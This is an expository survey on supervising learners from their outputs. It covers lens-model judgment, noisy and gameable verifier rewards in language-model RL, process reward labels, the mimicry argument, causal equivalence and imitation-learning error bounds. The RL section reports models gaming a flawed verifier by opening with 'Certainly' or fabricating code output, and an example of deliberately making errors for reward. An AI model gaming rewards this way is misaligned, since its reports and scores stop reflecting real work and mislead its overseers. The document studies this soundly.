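The formula's accuracy is G·Rₑ, so replacing the uneven trainee, who has perfect weights, with the formula raises accuracy from .40 to .50. Replacing the steady colleague leaves accuracy at .40, because the formula copies the colleague's poorer weights.

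Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, measure the gain as G·Rₑ minus the judge's accuracy. Substituting the full equation gives

gain = G·Rₑ(1 − Rₛ) − C·√(1 − Rₑ²)·√(1 − Rₛ²).

When C is positive, the formula omits the second term, which can reflect a judge's sound use of an interview detail that nobody coded. For the uneven trainee, a C of about .19 would cancel the whole gain. The studies that Kaufmann and Wittmann collected include some in which the formula did worse than the people it replaced.

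### Learning from many noisy experts

The same mechanism can let a language model outperform the people it learned from. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) studied models that learn to predict what a group of experts would do. Such a model gives each option the average of the probabilities the experts give it. They proved that if all the experts are equally represented and the model chooses options with those probabilities, it can't beat the best expert. But it may beat the best expert at a low "temperature", a setting at which it nearly always picks the most probable option, which amounts to taking a majority vote.

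A model that imitates a single expert can outperform that expert if the expert's mistakes are random. Suppose a chess player with ten legal moves finds the best move half the time and otherwise picks one of the ten at random. The player then chooses the best move with probability .55 and each of the others with probability .05. A model that samples from these probabilities plays the best move 55% of the time, while one that always picks the most likely move plays it every time.

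Zhang and colleagues tested this on real games, training separate models on players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 or 1500. At low temperature, the models trained on players up to 1000 and up to 1300 played at about 1500. The model trained on players up to 1500 didn't surpass those players. They suggest the likely reason is that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random slips, but a 1500-rated player doesn't resemble a 2000-rated player who makes random slips. Voting can remove mistakes that differ from player to player, but it can't add ideas that all the players lack. In positions common enough to compare, the moves in the 1500 data did vary less.

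Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, took this much further in an artificial setting. They made up a large set of facts, created 100 simulated experts who each knew a random fifth of them, and trained a small language model on what the experts wrote. The model got more than 80% of the facts right. On a typical fact, about 20 experts gave the true answer and the other 80 scattered their votes over many false ones. If those 80 had shared a single misconception, it would have received 80 votes to the true answer's 20. Abreu and colleagues accept that people who don't know a subject often share misconceptions. Even then, a model can do well if people write mostly about what they know.

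Partly shared errors are the more usual case. If n judges' errors have the same variance and correlate ρ with one another, averaging their scores reduces the error only as much as averaging

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent judges would. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of .21 among the errors of ten language models used as judges, which makes them worth about 3.5 independent judges. By the same formula, even an unlimited supply of such judges would be worth fewer than five. Choosing better judges may not help as much as one would hope, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the more accurate models are, the more their errors coincide.

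### Noisy rewards in reinforcement learning

Developers train many language models by reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers. The model writes several answers to each question, and a program called a verifier gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0. Training then makes the answers that scored above the average for that question more likely. Verifiers make mistakes, such as rejecting "0.5" when the answer key has "1/2", or accepting a faulty program because the tests are too easy.

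If the mistakes are random, the label-noise formula applies again. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, show that the expected reward is e + (1 − 2e) times the true reward. When wrong acceptances and wrong rejections have different rates, the factor 1 − 2e becomes

J = 1 − (share of wrong answers accepted) − (share of right answers rejected).

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what this does to training over time. In their model, the share p of answers that are wrong changes at the rate

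dp/dt = −ηJp²(1 − p)² / σ,

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. As long as J is positive, wrong answers eventually die out, and noise affects only how long that takes. At J = 0 the model learns nothing, and below zero the wrong answers take over. Their experiments on Python programming showed the same turning point.

But "eventually" can be a long time, and real training runs stop. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, concludes that random errors mostly slow learning, but also lower the final accuracy when the training budget is fixed or when a penalty keeps the model close to its starting point. One model it describes rose from 5% to 72% on a mathematics test when experimenters flipped the rewards on 40% of the questions, and reached 76% with clean rewards. But another model of similar size collapsed when 30% were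 flipped, which the theory doesn't predict.

The pattern of the flips matters as well as the rate. When Plesner and colleagues reversed the rewards for a whole group of answers at once, a programming model lost at most about 1 point at noise rates up to 20% and about 2 points at 30%, but it did much worse at 40% and above. Flipping individual answers' rewards did more damage at the same rate. This makes sense because training compares answers within a group. If all eight answers in a group are right, reversing every reward leaves them tied, but reversing one makes a correct answer look worse than the other seven. Most of these comparisons rest on only one or two training runs per setting.

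Verifier errors are far more dangerous when a model can learn to trigger them. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on arithmetic with a verifier that also accepted any answer containing a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the model learned to begin with it and stopped improving at 64% correct, against 86% with a sound verifier, according to Gupta and Joshi's figures. When the word was "python", the model learned to write computer code and make up its output, and it ended below 1% correct. A low initial error rate did not prevent this, because the model drove the rate up. When the verifier instead rejected correct answers in one format, it only delayed learning, because the model could switch to another format.

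A wrong answer key is also a systematic error, since it rewards the same wrong answer every time. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) rechecked supposedly wrong answers that earlier researchers had used to argue that models can learn from bad data, and found that at least 16% were right. Training on the truly wrong answers gave 8–10% lower accuracy than training on clean data. Those answers had come from the same model that Zhu and Kang were training, so it was rewarded for mistakes it already tended to make. Human errors also lowered accuracy. In a sample of 600 database questions, 62% needed correction, and models trained on the uncorrected version were 5–12% less accurate. Methods designed to correct for random noise didn't help.

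Zhu and Kang conclude that the earlier claims of robustness are invalid. This seems right for the studies that used the contaminated data, but the experiments that flipped rewards at random don't depend on that data. Zhu and Kang object to those experiments on the grounds that real errors are rarely random. Gupta and Joshi treat the two sets of results as compatible because the results concern different kinds of noise.

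### Automatically labeled steps

Process-based supervision needs labels for individual steps, and paying people to write them is expensive, so developers often estimate them. They have a language model finish a partial solution several times, and mark the last step of the partial solution as correct if at least one attempt reaches the right answer. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* that such labels matched human ones only 61–67% of the time. A wrong step can be marked correct because the model fixes the mistake in one of its attempts, and a correct step can be marked wrong because the model makes a later mistake in every attempt.

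These errors are also systematic. Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025) found in *SCAN* that labeling models tend to mark good steps as bad on questions they find hard. Stronger models have the opposite problem on questions they find easy, where they repair a mistake and so locate the error too late. Switching to a more capable labeling model therefore replaces one bias with another.

How much this matters depends on what the labels are for. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained one reward model on 860,000 automatically labeled examples and another on 264,000 labeled by people. On a test of finding the first wrong step in a solution, the model trained on automatic labels scored 40.1 and the one trained on human labels scored 56.5. But the model trained on automatic labels was slightly better at picking the best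 of eight finished solutions, with 65.9% correct against 64.9%. They attribute this to the automatic labels measuring the chance of reaching the right answer from a given point, which isn't the same as whether the step is right. Training on these labels nominally supervises the process, but much of the signal still comes from outcomes.

Cleaning the labels helps. Xie and colleagues discarded attempts that explicitly revised the step being labeled, which raised agreement with human labels to as much as 71%. Ding and colleagues adjusted each label for how often the labeling model could solve the question, and softened the labels just before the apparent error. These changes, together with more selective sampling, raised the score on the error-finding test from 19.9 to 59.1. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) reports that when a step is marked correct on the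 basis of only a few successful attempts, its label acts like a reversed one in training. Some methods tolerate a fair amount of noise. In *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026), the method kept 96% of its error-finding score when 20% of the correct solutions were replaced with flawed ones still labeled correct.

Even when trained on human labels, reward models tend to approve too many steps. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) traces this partly to the training data. In one widely used set, 73% of the steps are correct but only 14% of the complete solutions are. One reward model tested in the paper recognized 95% of correct steps but only 31% of incorrect ones.

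They also prove that wrong approvals limit accuracy when someone uses a reward model to choose among many answers. Suppose half the answers are right, and the reward model approves all of those and a fifth of the wrong ones. Then 83% of the approved answers are right, and generating more answers won't improve on that. If the reward model never approves a wrong answer but rejects some right ones, generating enough answers will produce a right one that it approves. Agrawal and colleagues infer that wrong rejections only slow the search, but their proof assumes no wrong approvals. If the reward model in the example also rejected 40% of the right answers, the limit would fall from 83% to 75%.

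## Theory: different processes that give the same answers

A supervisor often sees only a trainee's answers and wants to know how the trainee reached them. A more varied set of applicants would have shown that Hall and Novak used different facts. In the 1970s psychologists argued about the harder question of whether there are some differences between mental processes that no comparison of behavior could reveal, however varied the cases.

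### Anderson's mimicry argument

Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, argued that behavioral experiments alone could not settle a dispute about how the mind represents images. When someone imagines turning a tilted letter R upright, the mind might hold something like a picture or a list of statements about lines and angles.

Anderson divides any theory of this kind into three operations. E turns a stimulus S into an internal state, T turns one internal state into another, and D turns the last state into a response. An experimenter observes only S and the response, D(T(E(S))). Now take a one-to-one translation f from the first theory's states into a second theory's states, with an inverse f⁻¹ that a computer could calculate. The second theory can then use the operations

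E\* = f·E,  T\* = f·T·f⁻¹,  D\* = D·f⁻¹,

applied from right to left. Each f⁻¹ undoes the f before it, so the second theory's response is also D(T(E(S))), for every possible stimulus.

Anderson applies this to an experiment in which people see a tilted letter and decide whether it is normal or a mirror image. In the picture theory, the mind stores the letter as a grid of filled and empty squares, rotates the grid a little at a time until it is upright, and compares it with a stored grid. In the rival theory, the mind stores a description of the letter's line segments and a number for its angle of tilt, then changes that number a little at a time. People take longer when the letter is further from upright. Both theories predict this because a bigger tilt requires more steps.

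The rival theory must preserve every distinction the original makes. A theory in which the mind stores only the name of the letter couldn't mimic the picture theory, because it doesn't distinguish R from its mirror image. The rival must also run fast enough. In the worst case, it translates each state back into the original's form, applies the original operation and translates the result forward again, all in the time the original took for one step. Anderson replies that nobody knew enough about the brain to rule this out, and that there is usually a simpler rival anyway, as there is in the letter example.

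He allowed that physiological evidence, and perhaps parsimony, might decide between such theories. He also did not think that every theory was acceptable. Most theories of imagery make wrong predictions, and an experiment that refutes one of them also refutes every other theory that makes the same predictions.

### Response times, errors and interventions

Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, replied that the theorem doesn't support Anderson's conclusions, and that differences in representation can change performance qualitatively. Pylyshyn (1988), in *Rules and Representations*, restates an objection he first published in 1979. Two theories are weakly equivalent if they give the same outputs for the same inputs, and strongly equivalent only if they also go through the same steps. Suppose two theories predict the same response times, but the times come from an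 equation in one and from the number of steps in the other. Pylyshyn says that any psychologist would prefer the second, because it treats the times as evidence about the steps. This is a good reason to reject a contrived mimic, but it doesn't settle the case of the tilted letters, where both theories derive the times from the number of steps.

The more productive reply was to look for experiments where whole families of theories predict different results. Psychologists have long asked whether people process several items one at a time (serially) or all at once (in parallel). In 1966, Saul Sternberg had people search a short memorized list, and each extra item added about the same amount to their response time. Serial search would produce this straight-line increase, but so would a parallel process with limited capacity, because each item gets less capacity as the list grows. *Serial vs.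 Parallel Processing* (Townsend, 1990) makes this point in response to the many psychologists who took the line as proof of serial search. It also collects tests that better distinguish the two processes.

One test for distinguishing serial from parallel processes slows two parts of a task separately and then together. Suppose each part takes 300 milliseconds, and an experimenter can lengthen either to 400. A serial process takes 600 milliseconds, then 700 with one part slowed and 800 with both, so the delays add up. A parallel process that must finish both parts takes 300 milliseconds, then 400 whether one part is slowed or both. Real processing times vary from trial to trial, but Townsend reports proofs that when independent parallel processes must both finish, slowing both always adds less time than the sum of the separate delays.

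Accuracy can also distinguish serial from parallel processes. An experimenter shows five items together for 200 milliseconds on some trials, and one after another for 200 milliseconds each on others. A serial process has only about 40 milliseconds per item when the items appear together, so accuracy should drop. If it doesn't, the process is probably parallel. If it does, the evidence for a serial process is weaker, because accuracy would also drop in a parallel process with limited capacity. The types of errors people make can help too. When time runs out, a serial process should leave at most one item half finished, while a parallel process can leave several, and people will then confuse several items with similar-looking ones.

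Tests like these would also distinguish the officer who adds points from the one who breaks ties, although the two always choose the same applicant. If the savings figures were hard to read, the officer who adds points would slow down on every pair, while the one who breaks ties would slow down only when the applicants tied on both history and job. That would happen in one pair in four if each fact were equally likely to be present or absent and the facts were unrelated.

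None of this refutes Anderson's theorem, because every test needs assumptions, as Townsend acknowledges, such as that slowing one part of a task leaves the other parts unchanged. He also warns that a test's answer may hold only under some conditions, since people who can process simple patterns in parallel seem to switch to serial processing when the patterns get complicated. But the theorem is less worrying for a supervisor than it sounds, because Anderson's mimics give the same response as the original theory to every stimulus, including ones nobody has tried. Anderson agrees with those who find the difference between such theories "almost meaningless". A bank that cares only about its decisions can ignore that kind of difference, but not one like the difference between Hall and Novak, which shows up as soon as the applicants change.

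### How much a right answer proves

So the useful question is how often a bad process would have produced the same right answer. Suppose that, before seeing any answers, a supervisor thinks a trainee has a sound process with probability p. A sound process always gives the right answer, and an unsound one hits it with probability g. Right answers come from sound processes with probability p and from unsound ones with probability (1 − p)g, so the probability that a right answer came from a sound process is

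p / (p + (1 − p)g).

If 60 of 100 trainees have a sound process, p = .6. On a yes-or-no question, an unsound process that amounts to guessing is right half the time (g = .5), so the 60 sound trainees and 20 of the others answer correctly. A right answer then raises the probability of a sound process only from .6 to .75. If the answer is a number that an unsound process would get right once in a thousand tries, the probability rises to .999. A right answer multiplies the odds of a sound process by 1/g, which is 2 for the yes-or-no question and 1,000 for the number.

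If even a sound process is right only 80% of the time, a right answer to the yes-or-no question gives a probability of .71 that the process is sound, and a wrong answer lowers the probability to .375 rather than to zero.

Estimates of g based only on the number of possible answers are often badly wrong. Nwadike and colleagues quote a question from a test of common sense: Sammy wanted to go where the people were, so where might he go? One of the five options is "populated areas". For a process that guesses at random, g is .2, and a right answer would raise the supervisor's probability from about .6 to .88. But a model that merely associates "people" with "populated" will pick the right option nearly every time. For that process g is close to 1, and a right answer leaves the supervisor's probability at about .6.

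A large answer space does not stop a model from answering from memory either. If a mathematics problem and its solution were in the model's training data, it can recall a ten-digit answer as easily as a yes or a no. Nwadike and colleagues point to researchers who replaced a fixed set of school mathematics problems with many controlled variants. Changing the numbers in a problem makes a recalled answer wrong, which lowers g again.

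Asking more questions helps only if the unsound process fails on some of them. If that process guesses, ten yes-or-no questions are as good as one question with 1,024 possible answers. But if all ten have the same giveaway, a process that relies on it will get all ten right, and the supervisor learns about as much as from one question.

### Right for the right reasons

The formula treats a process as either sound or unsound, but a judgment usually has parts, and some can be right while others are wrong. Bovens and Rabinowicz (2006) studied committee decisions of this sort in *Democratic answers to complex questions*. Their example is a university department that should give tenure only to candidates who are good enough at both teaching and research.

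A single member judges each of the two premises correctly with probability .8, independently of the other premise. If both premises are false, the member reaches the wrong verdict only by getting both wrong, which has probability .2 × .2 = .04, so the verdict is right 96% of the time. But the member judges both premises correctly only .8 × .8 = 64% of the time. If both premises are true, a single mistake makes the member reject the candidate, so the verdict is right exactly when both premise judgments are.

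| Truth of the premises | Right verdict | Both premises judged rightly | Share of right verdicts that have right reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both true | 64% | 64% | 100% |
| One true, one false | 84% | 64% | 76% |
| Both false | 96% | 64% | 67% |

The member judges premises equally well in all three rows, but the verdicts look most accurate where they are least informative about the reasons. When a claim needs every premise to be true, a correct yes guarantees that the member judged every premise correctly, but a correct no does not. A supervisor who wants to learn about a trainee's reasoning from verdicts alone should therefore look at the correct approvals. For a claim that needs only one true premise, the supervisor should look at the correct rejections instead. The training experiments discussed below measure how often language models reach correct verdicts with flawed critiques.

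A tenure committee can vote separately on two premises, teaching and research, and derive its decision from the results, or it can vote directly on tenure. Separate votes are always at least as likely to produce the right decision for the right reasons. If a majority is right about both premises, then a majority is right about each. But a majority can be right about each without a majority being right about both, because the two majorities may consist of different people. For example, if members are right 60% of the time on each premise, only 36% of them will be right about both. In a committee of several hundred, separate votes will then almost always get both premises right, but a majority of members will almost never be right about both.

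Direct voting is sometimes more likely than separate votes to reach the right verdict. In *Democracy and Argument*, a shorter version of the paper, Bovens and Rabinowicz find that this happens when the committee is small, its members are not very competent, and few candidates are good enough. For example, suppose three members are each right 60% of the time on each premise, and each premise is true for half the candidates. Bovens and Rabinowicz's formulas then show direct voting reaching the right verdict 73% of the time and separate votes 71%. But direct voting reaches the right verdict for the right reasons only 30% of the time, compared with 42% for separate votes. The procedure favored would therefore depend on whether the reward was for correct verdicts, which would favor direct voting, or for correct premises, which would favor separate votes.

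Direct voting is more accurate here because it rejects more candidates, and three quarters of the candidates deserve rejection. A committee that rejected everyone without review would be right 75% of the time, more often than either procedure.

### Causes and proxies

Suppose that whether applicants repay depends entirely on whether they have a steady income. The bank's records also show whether their wages arrive by direct deposit. This is a proxy, a fact that has no effect on repayment but usually accompanies its cause. Income and direct deposit agree in 95% of past cases, so a trainee who learns to look at income is right every time, while one who learns to look at direct deposit is right 95% of the time. Then the bank starts deciding by coin toss which applicants get direct deposit. The first trainee is still right every time, but the second is now right 50% of the time, because a coin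 toss agrees with an applicant's income only half the time.

The supervisor can use the answer formula to choose cases. Suppose the probability that the trainee looks at income is .6, and that otherwise the trainee looks at direct deposit. One right answer on an ordinary past case raises that probability to only .61, because g is .95. After the coin toss g is .5, and one right answer raises it to .75. If the supervisor picks a case where income and direct deposit disagree, g is zero, and a single answer shows which one the trainee looks at.

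The link sometimes breaks without an experiment, as when the bank opens a branch in a town where most wages are paid in cash. But somebody has to notice that the link could break. Experiments on shortcuts show that trained neural networks also learn proxies of this kind.

### Markov equivalence

Hall and Novak, or the two trainees above, come apart on a few ordinary cases, so enough records will eventually tell them apart. For some causal questions, no quantity of records is enough. Researchers draw a causal theory as a graph, with an arrow from each cause to its effect and no loops. Consider three facts about applicants. A steady job may build up savings, which then keep the credit history clean:

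job → savings → history.

Or a clean history may bring cheap credit and leave more to save, and savings may let people hold out for a job they will keep:

history → savings → job.

Or savings may do both:

job ← savings → history.

All three graphs imply only that job and history are related overall but unrelated among applicants with the same savings. Any table of records that fits one graph therefore fits the other two. Graphs that fit exactly the same tables belong to the same Markov equivalence class.

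A fourth graph, job → savings ← history, is not in the class. Job and history are unrelated overall, but they become related among applicants with the same savings, because someone who saved that much without a steady job probably has a clean history. *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models* (Verma and Pearl, 1990) gave a general test for equivalence. In its usual form, as stated in *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026), two graphs are equivalent if and only if they have the same skeleton and the same v-structures. The skeleton is the set of connections without their arrowheads. A v-structure is a place where arrows from two facts meet at a third and the two facts have no direct connection, as at savings in the fourth graph.

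Interventions can separate equivalent graphs. Suppose a charity gives money to randomly chosen applicants, so that their savings no longer depend on anything else. Only their credit histories would change under the first graph, only their jobs under the second, and both under the third, so one experiment on savings is enough to distinguish them. If the charity gave out steady jobs instead, savings and histories would improve under the first graph, but neither would change under the second or third, so those two would remain indistinguishable. *Differentiable Causal Discovery from Interventional Data* (2020) illustrates with small graphs that an intervention at either end of an arrow identifies its direction, while one elsewhere may not. With enough interventions, researchers can identify the whole graph, according to *Causal Structure Learning* (2022). Records alone may be enough if researchers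 assume something about the form of the relationships.

The same problem arises with an officer's written reasons. The officer may have reasoned on paper and then decided, or decided first and then written a justification. The facts of the case influence both the notes and the decision, so all three are directly connected whichever way the arrow between notes and decision points. The two graphs therefore have the same skeleton and no v-structures, and a supervisor couldn't tell them apart even by reading every file in the bank. Someone would have to change the notes before the officer decides and see whether the decision changes. The order of events doesn't help much, because the officer may have decided privately before writing anything. The same is true of a language model's trace, which always comes before the answer, because the answer may already be fixed before the model writes the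 trace.

If a decider keeps doing well as conditions change, we can infer something about its process. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) proves that any agent that stays close to the best possible performance across a large enough set of changed conditions must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. The closer the agent is to the best performance, the closer its model is to the true one. The proof recovers the causal model from the agent's decisions under the various changes, so in principle a supervisor could do the same. This limits how much processes can differ while producing the same outcomes. However, the result requires much more than a high score on an ordinary test, and it concerns what the agent has learned about causes, not the steps it goes through, so Anderson's mimics would all pass.

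### The coin the imitator cannot see

Copying a process can also fail to reproduce its outcomes, even when the copy looks perfect in the records. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) gives an example that amounts to a coin game. An expert sees how a fair coin has landed, names that side, and wins every time. An imitator has a complete record of the expert's calls but can't see the coin. The record shows heads half the time and tails the other half, so the imitator calls each equally often and wins half the time, which is the best anyone can do without seeing the coin.

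The second example comes from research that uses drones to film highway traffic. The film records each car's speed and position and how the driver accelerates or brakes. Drivers also use the tail lights of the car in front, which an overhead camera can't capture. In a simplified version where each variable has two possible values, the drivers always act correctly, but a policy that accelerates exactly as often as they do in every recorded situation acts correctly half the time.

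In bank lending, an interview could play the role of the coin. Suppose half the applicants with clean files would repay, and an experienced officer can tell which half by talking to them. The officer approves that half, so the files show a 50% approval rate for these applicants. A trainee who works from the files and approves a random 50% matches the officer's policy on every recorded cue, but half of the trainee's loans go bad.

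In the lens model equation, all of the expert's skill in the coin game is in C. An analyst who has only the decisions and the recorded cues can't tell this skill from inconsistency, because in both cases the judge seems to treat identical files differently. Comparing the decisions with the outcomes would tell them apart, but imitation learning is mostly used where nobody has recorded how well the expert's actions turned out.

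A hidden cue doesn't always make copying fail. Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim prove that copying works if the imitator sees everything the expert acts on. When the imitator sees less, copying is guaranteed to reproduce the expert's results only if some set of recorded cues accounts for every link between action and result other than the effect of the action itself. Suppose the officer approves more applicants when in a good mood, and mood has nothing to do with repayment. A trainee who doesn't know the officer's mood, but approves the same share of each kind of file, will disagree with the officer about many individual applicants but be right just as often. The interview is different because it is related to both approval and repayment.

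When the condition fails, more detailed knowledge of the data can sometimes still allow the imitator to succeed. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) distinguishes information that only the expert sees from disturbances that neither the expert nor the imitator sees. Its method uses the earlier part of each recorded run to work around both, and it did better than previous causal methods on simulated control tasks. This can work when the earlier data contain traces of the hidden information. Earlier tosses of a fair coin contain no information about the current one, so the imitator in the coin game would have to be shown the coin.

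## Theory: from single steps to final results

A loan officer checks an applicant's papers, verifies the income and works out what the applicant can afford before deciding. A language model may write hundreds of steps before its answer. A trainee who copies nearly every step correctly may still reach the wrong result most of the time. Whether that happens depends largely on what follows a mistake.

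### Errors that stay and errors that get fixed

Suppose a trainee does a 20-step calculation and gets each step right with probability .95, independently of the others. If a single mistake makes the result wrong, the result is right with probability .95²⁰, or about 36%. With 100 steps, the probability is below 1%.

Now suppose the trainee sometimes notices mistakes. While the work is on track, each step introduces an error with probability e = .05. Once it is off track, each step repairs the error with probability r. The chance of being on track then settles at

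r / (r + e).

If the trainee repairs half of all live errors at each step, the chance of having no live error is 91% after both 20 and 100 steps. If the trainee repairs only a tenth of them, the chance is 68% after 20 steps. A trainee who never repaired anything would have to get 99.5% of steps right to reach 91% after 20 steps.

So two trainees can be equally likely to make a mistake at any step and still differ by 55 percentage points in how often their final results are correct. The trainee who repairs half the errors also gets through all 20 steps without a mistake only 36% of the time, so about 60% of that trainee's correct results come from work that contains a mistake. A supervisor who rejected every solution containing a wrong step would discard those correct results. The audits discussed below measure how far errors spread in language models' traces.

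### Copying an expert from recordings

In imitation learning, a system learns from recordings of an expert's actions. When the system runs, its own actions determine which situations it encounters, so one mistake can take it somewhere the expert never went. A car trained on recordings of perfect lane-keeping has no examples of how to return from the edge of the road.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting loss can grow with the square of the number of steps. Let ε be the average probability that the learner departs from the expert in situations the expert meets, let T be the number of steps, and let each step cost between 0 and 1. The probability of a first mistake is at most ε per step on average, so it is at most Tε over the whole task. After that mistake the learner may pay the full cost at every remaining step, which adds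 at most T. The extra cost is therefore at most

T × ε × T = T²ε.

For example, suppose a learner has a one-in-a-thousand chance of departing from the expert at each step and never returns once it does. It spends an average of 4.9 steps off course in a task of 100 steps and 18.8 in a task of 200, so doubling the task's length almost quadruples the number of steps off course.

Loss can grow this way even when a second mistake undoes the first. For example, a clerk might update a yes-or-no record after each event, working from the previous entry, and get 1% of the updates wrong. If someone supplies the correct previous entry each time, about one in 100 entries will be wrong. If the clerk works from their own entries, about 29 of the 100 will be wrong, according to a formula that *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell,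 2010) takes from Kääriäinen.

The bound is smaller when only the final answer counts. Wu, Wang and Yao (2026), in *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?*, prove that if two policies' action probabilities differ by at most ε in every situation, their average final scores differ by at most BTε, where B is the range of possible scores and T is the number of steps. If the answer is scored as right or wrong, B is 1, so the bound grows only in proportion to T. If each step can lose up to 1 point, B is T and the bound is T²ε again. But with ε = .05 and 20 steps, the bound for a right-or-wrong answer is 1, which doesn't rule out any gap.

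These worst-case bounds hold for every task, including the one where errors do the most damage. Some tasks come close to T²ε, but the bound doesn't predict what happens in a typical task, where the learner may often recover from its errors.

### Correcting the learner where it goes wrong

Ross and Bagnell's remedy was to let the expert teach the learner in the situations the learner reaches. One version trained a separate policy for each step, which is impractical for long tasks. Ross and colleagues replaced it with a simpler procedure called DAgger. The learner first trains on the expert's runs. In each later round, the learner acts, the expert says what they would have done in each situation it reached, and the learner retrains on all the examples collected so far.

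The proof replaces the expert with the learner one step at a time. Suppose the learner takes the first ten steps in one run and the first eleven in another, and the expert finishes both. The runs can differ in cost only if the learner and the expert disagree at the eleventh step. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost when the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Summing over all T steps, the learner's extra cost is at most uTε, where ε is now the rate at which it disagrees with the expert in situations it reaches itself.

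If the expert can get back on course within a few steps, u stays small however long the task is, and the loss grows only in proportion to T. But if the expert can't recover, as when the car has gone over a cliff, u can be as large as T, and the bound is quadratic again.

### When recordings are enough

An expert who can answer questions throughout training is expensive, and learning from recordings alone sometimes works well. According to *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025), Foster, Block and Misra showed in 2024 that a longer task need not make imitation worse when the choices are discrete, like words or chess moves. The result requires the learner to minimize the log-loss, which penalizes it for giving a low probability to what the expert did.

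A simple case shows how this is possible. Suppose the learner starts with a fixed list of candidate policies that includes the expert's, and discards any that differs from the expert in 100 recorded runs. A policy that differs from the expert at least once in 10% of runs would survive with probability .9¹⁰⁰, about 1 in 38,000, however long the runs are. The quadratic bound still holds, but it is stated for a given error rate per step. Here longer runs lower that rate, because each one offers more chances to catch a bad policy.

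The argument works only if the expert's policy is on the list. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) deals with learners that can't represent the expert exactly and so will make some mistakes. Errors can again compound quadratically for methods that use only recordings, and the paper turns to interactive methods.

It also requires actions that a learner can copy exactly. This rules out steering angles, because a learner can get very close to the right angle but will almost never match it exactly. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that such tiny errors can grow exponentially, even in systems where disturbances die out with or without the expert's control. If the imitator's policy is smooth and deterministic, like the expert's, its error can grow by a factor of at least 1.05 per step, or about 130 over 100 steps, until it reaches a ceiling. Adding the same amount of random noise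 everywhere doesn't help.

The proof uses two possible worlds, each with a different expert. Each expert keeps their own world stable, but the same behavior would destabilize the other world, and the recordings aren't enough to determine which world the learner is in. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but it wouldn't imitate either expert. In a simulation of such a system, doing nothing kept the system closer to the expert's course in the long run than any of the learned policies did.

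"Worst case" has a slightly different meaning here. Every learning method that produces simple policies fails this badly on some task in the family, but it may not on another. Simchowitz and colleagues also describe ways to avoid this failure. The learner can commit to several actions at a time or use a policy whose randomness varies with the situation. Plain copying also works if the expert's recordings cover a wide enough spread of situations. When the system itself may be unstable, no method that relies on recordings alone can rule out exponential growth.

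### When step rewards preserve the best outcome

A supervisor can reward a learner's steps, instead of having the learner copy steps, and let the learner look for the highest total reward. Suppose a tutor gives a student one point for every mistake the student finds and corrects. The student can earn any number of points by making mistakes on purpose and correcting them. If the tutor also takes away a point for each new mistake, making a mistake and correcting it earns nothing.

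Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this idea into a general rule. Give every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and pay a bonus of

Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

for each move from s to s′. (If later rewards count for less by a factor γ per step, the bonus is γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).) For the tutor, the potential is minus the number of uncorrected mistakes. Over a whole run the potentials in between cancel, leaving only the last minus the first. If every final state has a potential of zero, all runs from the same start earn the same total bonus, so adding it to the outcome reward can't change which policy is best. If final potentials vary, the student can profit from finishing with work that looks good, whatever the answer.

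Ng and colleagues also proved that, unless the designer knows more about the task, any bonus that is not potential-based may give a worse policy the highest total reward. They trace some well-known "bugs" in reward design to this. However, their theorem concerns bonuses added to an outcome reward. Without that reward, potential-based bonuses give every policy the same total, so the learner has no reason to prefer a good one.

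Wu and colleagues state a condition that covers step rewards of any kind. It uses two values for each action available in a situation. The first is the highest total of step rewards the learner could expect from then on, and the second is the best final outcome it could expect after the same action. Every policy that maximizes the step rewards also achieves the best outcome if and only if, in every situation, all the actions with the highest first value also have the highest second value.

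The proof is short. If the condition holds, any action the learner picks is among the best for the outcome. If it fails somewhere, at least one action with the highest step-reward total is worse for the outcome, and the learner may pick it. The condition nearly restates the goal, but it shows that step rewards needn't equal the outcome values, as long as they rank the right actions highest. An approximate version is more useful in practice. If the best action always beats the inferior ones by at least m in outcome value, and every step-reward total is less than m/2 from the corresponding outcome value, the learner will still pick a best action.

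### A two-step example where the condition fails

Suppose a loan officer may make two inquiries about an applicant who is equally likely to repay or default. The supervisor rewards each inquiry by how much it raises the chance of a correct decision. Checking the credit score raises that chance from 50% to 70%, and a second inquiry then raises it to 75%. Asking for the employer's name leaves the chance at 50%, but the officer then knows which payroll office to call, and that call raises the chance to 95%.

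| First inquiry | Gain from first step | Gain from second step | Final chance of a correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit score | .20 | .05 | .75 |
| Employer's name | 0 | .45 | .95 |

If the supervisor rates each inquiry only by its immediate gain, the officer will ask for the credit score and end up at 75%. The condition fails at the first step, even though the supervisor has rated every step accurately.

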